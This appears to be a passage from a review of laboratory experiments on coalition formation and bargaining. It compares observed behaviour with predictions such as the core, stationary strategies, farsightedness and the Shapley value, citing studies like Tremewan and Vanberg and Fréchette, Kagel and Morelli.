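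The core also predicts choices less well when a committee makes several decisions. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) used two sets of preferences from Fiorina and Plott but had each committee decide repeatedly. The choices moved away from the core as the experiment went on, and an empty core again had no noticeable effect. One possible reason is that members who will meet again can exchange favours across decisions, which the core of a single decision does not account for.

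### Three players who can change partners at any time

*The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2015) tested the majority game with 72 people in groups of three. In each second, any two players could divide 12 points by selecting the same division on their screens. Players could not talk, but could make or accept a proposal at any time. An agreement lasted only while two players kept it selected. Each game ended after 30 seconds of agreement, and everyone played 20 games with changing partners.

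As before, the core is empty and the three equal splits between two players form a stable set. The table shows what happened in the last ten games.

| Division of 12 points | Share of time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Equal among all three | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| Equal between two | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Unequal between two | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Unequal among all three | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

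Players spent two-thirds of the time in divisions that left someone with nothing, but these agreements rarely lasted. When an equal pair broke up, the excluded player most often formed a new pair with one of the previous partners. In about half of these new pairs, that partner received more than 6 points. This matches the usual story about an empty core, in which the excluded player makes one member of the pair a better offer.

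The equal three-way division does not fit that explanation. It was the longest-lasting agreement, even though any two players could have raised their payoffs from 4 points to 6 by excluding the third. Leaving it may bring no lasting gain, because if equal pairs keep forming and each player is left out a third of the time, everyone averages 4 points, the same as under the three-way division but with more risk. Players who described themselves as unwilling to take risks directed a larger share of their clicks to the three-way division, as did players who scored higher on a measure of agreeableness. Both caution and concern for others may therefore have helped it last.

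Collins and Etemadidavan (2022), in *Humans and the core partition*, tested the core in a different game, where players hold gloves and need partners to make pairs. A person played alongside computer-controlled players in each of 62 games. The coalitions that formed matched the core's prediction in about 42% of the games.

### What proposers take

*Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005) compares two sets of rules for five people dividing $60 by majority vote. Players interacted through computers and knew each other only by numbers, which changed between rounds. Thirty people played under each set of rules, and 15 of them later returned for another session.

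In the offer game, a randomly chosen player proposes a complete division of the $60 and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, another proposer is drawn at random, and the $60 does not shrink. A player who rejects a proposal can expect $12 on average from continuing, so with stationary strategies the proposer should offer $12 to each of two others and keep $36. In the demand game, players take turns, in random order, stating how much they want for themselves. A coalition can form once three players' demands add up to no more than $60. The first three players should each ask for $20, because later players can pass over anyone who asks for more.

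| Rules | Predicted share for the first player | Average among new players | Average among returning players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers | 60% | 39% | 40% |
| Demands | 33% | 34% | 35% |

The averages are for agreements with the smallest possible majority. The first player did better under the offer rules, as predicted, but by about 6 percentage points instead of 27. A modeller who relied on the exact predictions would greatly overestimate how much the choice between these procedures matters.

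The proposers had good reason to ask for less than the theory predicts. Only 41% of votes were in favour when a player was offered between $12 and $13.99, compared with 89% between $18 and $19.99. Suppose two voters decide independently at these rates, and a failed proposal leaves the proposer with an average of $12. Offering two players $12 each then gives the proposer an expected payoff of

0.41² × 36 + (1 − 0.41²) × 12 ≈ $16,

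while offering $18 each gives

0.89² × 24 + (1 − 0.89²) × 12 ≈ $21.50.

The theory fails here mainly because voters reject offers that it predicts they will accept. These rejections also delay agreement. The theory predicts that the first proposal will always pass, but only 62% of rounds with new players and 50% of rounds with returning players ended at that stage. The prediction about coalition size was more accurate. In the offer game, 77% of new players' agreements and 94% of returning players' agreements included only as many people as a majority required.

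Voters seemed to care more about their own share than about equality. Fréchette and colleagues found that voters showed little concern for players who received nothing, as long as their own share was large enough. McKelvey had found a similar result in 1991 with three-person committees. In one version, members could choose an option that paid everyone the same, but more than 95% of outcomes were unequal, close to the 100% that theory predicted.

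Ideas about a reasonable share can still affect who joins a coalition. In another version of the offer game, one player had three votes and the other four had one each, so a small player needed either the large player or all three of the other small players. The theory predicts that small proposers choose the large player 25% of the time. In coalitions with no more members than necessary, new players did so 70% of the time and returning players 74%. They could keep about half the money by inviting the large player, but only about a third by inviting the other small players.

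Fréchette and colleagues then paid the large player only a third of any winnings, as if that player represented a party of three. This does not change the theoretical prediction, but large players now insisted on larger shares, and small players chose them as partners only 39% to 42% of the time when proposing. Large players who kept all their winnings had accepted less, because one person with a generous payoff is easier to satisfy than three people who each want a reasonable share.

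Patience also matters less than predicted. In other experiments by Fréchette and colleagues, which Palfrey reviews, three-person groups lost half the available money each time a proposal failed. Experienced partners then accepted less, as the theory predicts, but the effect was considerably smaller than predicted.

### Whether people look ahead

Farsighted models and subgame perfect equilibrium require players to work out what will follow their first move. Eckel and Holt tested this ability in 1989 with eight committees of nine people. Each committee first chose between A and C, then between the winner and B. Three members preferred A to C and C to B, three preferred C to B and B to A, and three preferred B to A and A to C.

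If A wins the first vote, it loses to B in the second by 6 votes to 3. The three members who like A best should therefore vote for C in the first vote, because C would defeat B and give them their second choice instead of their worst. None of the 24 people in this position did so in their committee's first meeting. But when members kept the same preferences for two or more consecutive meetings, their committees eventually chose C in all ten sequences. People could learn where the first vote led from experience, without having worked it out in advance. This is a problem for predictions about treaties or mergers that the parties negotiate only once.

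*Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2019) found that when players' alternatives directly determined their bargaining power, proposers could identify partners who would accept little. Proposers were less successful in more complex settings, where this is harder to work out.

In Tremewan and Vanberg's experiment, players usually chose divisions that gave them at least as much as the previous agreement. They did so in 87% of proposals and 78% of acceptances in the last ten games. Tremewan and Vanberg used the observed changes between agreements to calculate what each choice would earn over time, and found that the larger immediate payoff was almost always the better long-term choice too. The main exception was a player with 11 of the 12 points, who would have done slightly better over time with 10. The experiment therefore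 cannot show whether most players were short-sighted or looked ahead, because looking ahead would rarely have changed their choices.

*Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* (2025) tested whether people negotiate better when they consider the other players' perspectives. The 726 participants negotiated online in groups of three, as transport companies with loads of 4, 3 and 2 tons. A coalition needed a total of 5 tons, so any two players could form one, and the theory treats all three as equally strong. Players who naturally tended to take others' perspectives did better, but instructing people to do so did not help. A model that includes only what each coalition can obtain leaves out this difference in skill.

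The evidence on stationary strategies is mixed. Fréchette and colleagues tested whether players in the offer game punished a failed proposer by leaving that person out of their own next proposal. Players with equal votes did not depart significantly from choosing partners at random, which is consistent with stationary behaviour.

Tremewan and Vanberg (2016) found more dependence on the past. Players were more willing to give up an immediate gain to stay in a coalition that had already proved stable. In the 2015 version of the study, players were less likely to accept a better outside offer if their current partner had ignored such offers, but this related form of loyalty disappeared after the first ten games once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals. Experience may therefore make stationarity a better approximation, although the published result suggests that some loyalty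 remains.

### How often everyone joins

In the majority game, a third player adds nothing to the total, so testing whether groups waste part of what they could obtain requires a game in which the grand coalition produces more than smaller ones. In *An experiment on the Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) compared two bargaining games that, in theory, both lead to the Shapley value on average. Players make offers in Hart and Mas-Colell's game, while in Winter's they state what they demand for joining a coalition.

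In theory, the two games produce the same average payoffs, but in the experiment they did not. Players cooperated and reached efficient agreements more often in Hart and Mas-Colell's game, while Winter's game divided the payoffs in a way that better reflected the differences between players. A proof that two games lead to the same solution therefore does not show that people will behave the same way in both.

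People can also behave similarly when the predictions differ. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022) ran three versions of Winter's game in *An experiment on demand commitment bargaining*. One had a single bargaining period, and the others had two periods with either a low or a high cost of delay. The coalitions and payoffs were similar across the three versions, although the predictions were different.

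*An experimental Nash program* (2025) compared structured offer and demand games with looser versions of each. Under the looser rules, groups formed the grand coalition significantly more often and wasted less. The choice between offers and demands affected the division in the structured games but made little difference in the looser ones. Free-form chat also led to more equal divisions. The Shapley value divides everything the grand coalition can obtain, so the theory predicts that this coalition will always form. The structured games fell short of that prediction, and their rules caused some of the inefficiency.

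Public goods are a harder test because people may gain more by staying outside the coalition, as in the five-player contribution game. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players set up an institution that could punish members who failed to contribute. Their theory allows institutions that cover only some of the players. In the experiment, institutions formed and raised both cooperation and the group's total payoff, but success was not guaranteed.

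Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that institutions almost never formed when group size rose from four people to eight or twelve. In the treaty model, by contrast, the number of countries does not affect the size of the largest stable treaty. Most of the experiments described here used groups of three to five, so modellers should be cautious about applying their results to larger negotiations. Some results do carry over to Plott's larger committees, but the members of those committees did not have to decide whether to join.

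The results also depend on what the coalition requires of its members. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* tested coalitions whose members had to choose the contributions that were best for the coalition as a whole, as treaty members do in the climate example. Few people joined, which supports the theory's pessimistic prediction.

### The experimenter's choice of rules

All these experiments test how people behave under rules the experimenter has chosen. A finding that proposers take 40% under the offer rules does not show that a group left to itself would use those rules. Even in a free-form experiment, the experimenter chooses some of the rules. Tremewan and Vanberg let players act at any time, but decided that two votes were enough, that players would be anonymous, and that agreements could end after a second.

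The outcomes of real negotiations may not reveal which rules the negotiators used. Political scientists have tried to infer the rules from how parties in coalition governments share ministries. One study found that parties received ministries in proportion to their seats, which suggests bargaining by demands. Another found an advantage for the party proposing the government, which suggests bargaining by offers. Fréchette and colleagues applied the same statistical methods to their experiments, where they knew the rules. The methods could not distinguish the two procedures because people behaved too similarly under them. The same methods identified the rules correctly when applied to simulated players who behaved exactly as the theory predicts.

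In *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (2008), Nash proposed modelling cooperation as one player accepting another as an agent. In 2012, Nagel, Nash and colleagues used this idea in three-person experiments, where a player could hand over bargaining rights to someone else. Tremewan and Vanberg explain that the game was repeated and any division could be an equilibrium, so non-cooperative theory gave no specific prediction, even though the experimenters had specified every rule. Nagel and colleagues therefore took their hypotheses from cooperative theory.

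Researchers can also let participants choose part of the procedure. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) had groups choose their own voting rule, and found only one earlier experiment that had allowed this, with a choice between simple majority and unanimity. Choosing how many votes a proposal needs is still a much narrower decision than choosing who may propose, whether members can leave and how long an agreement lasts.
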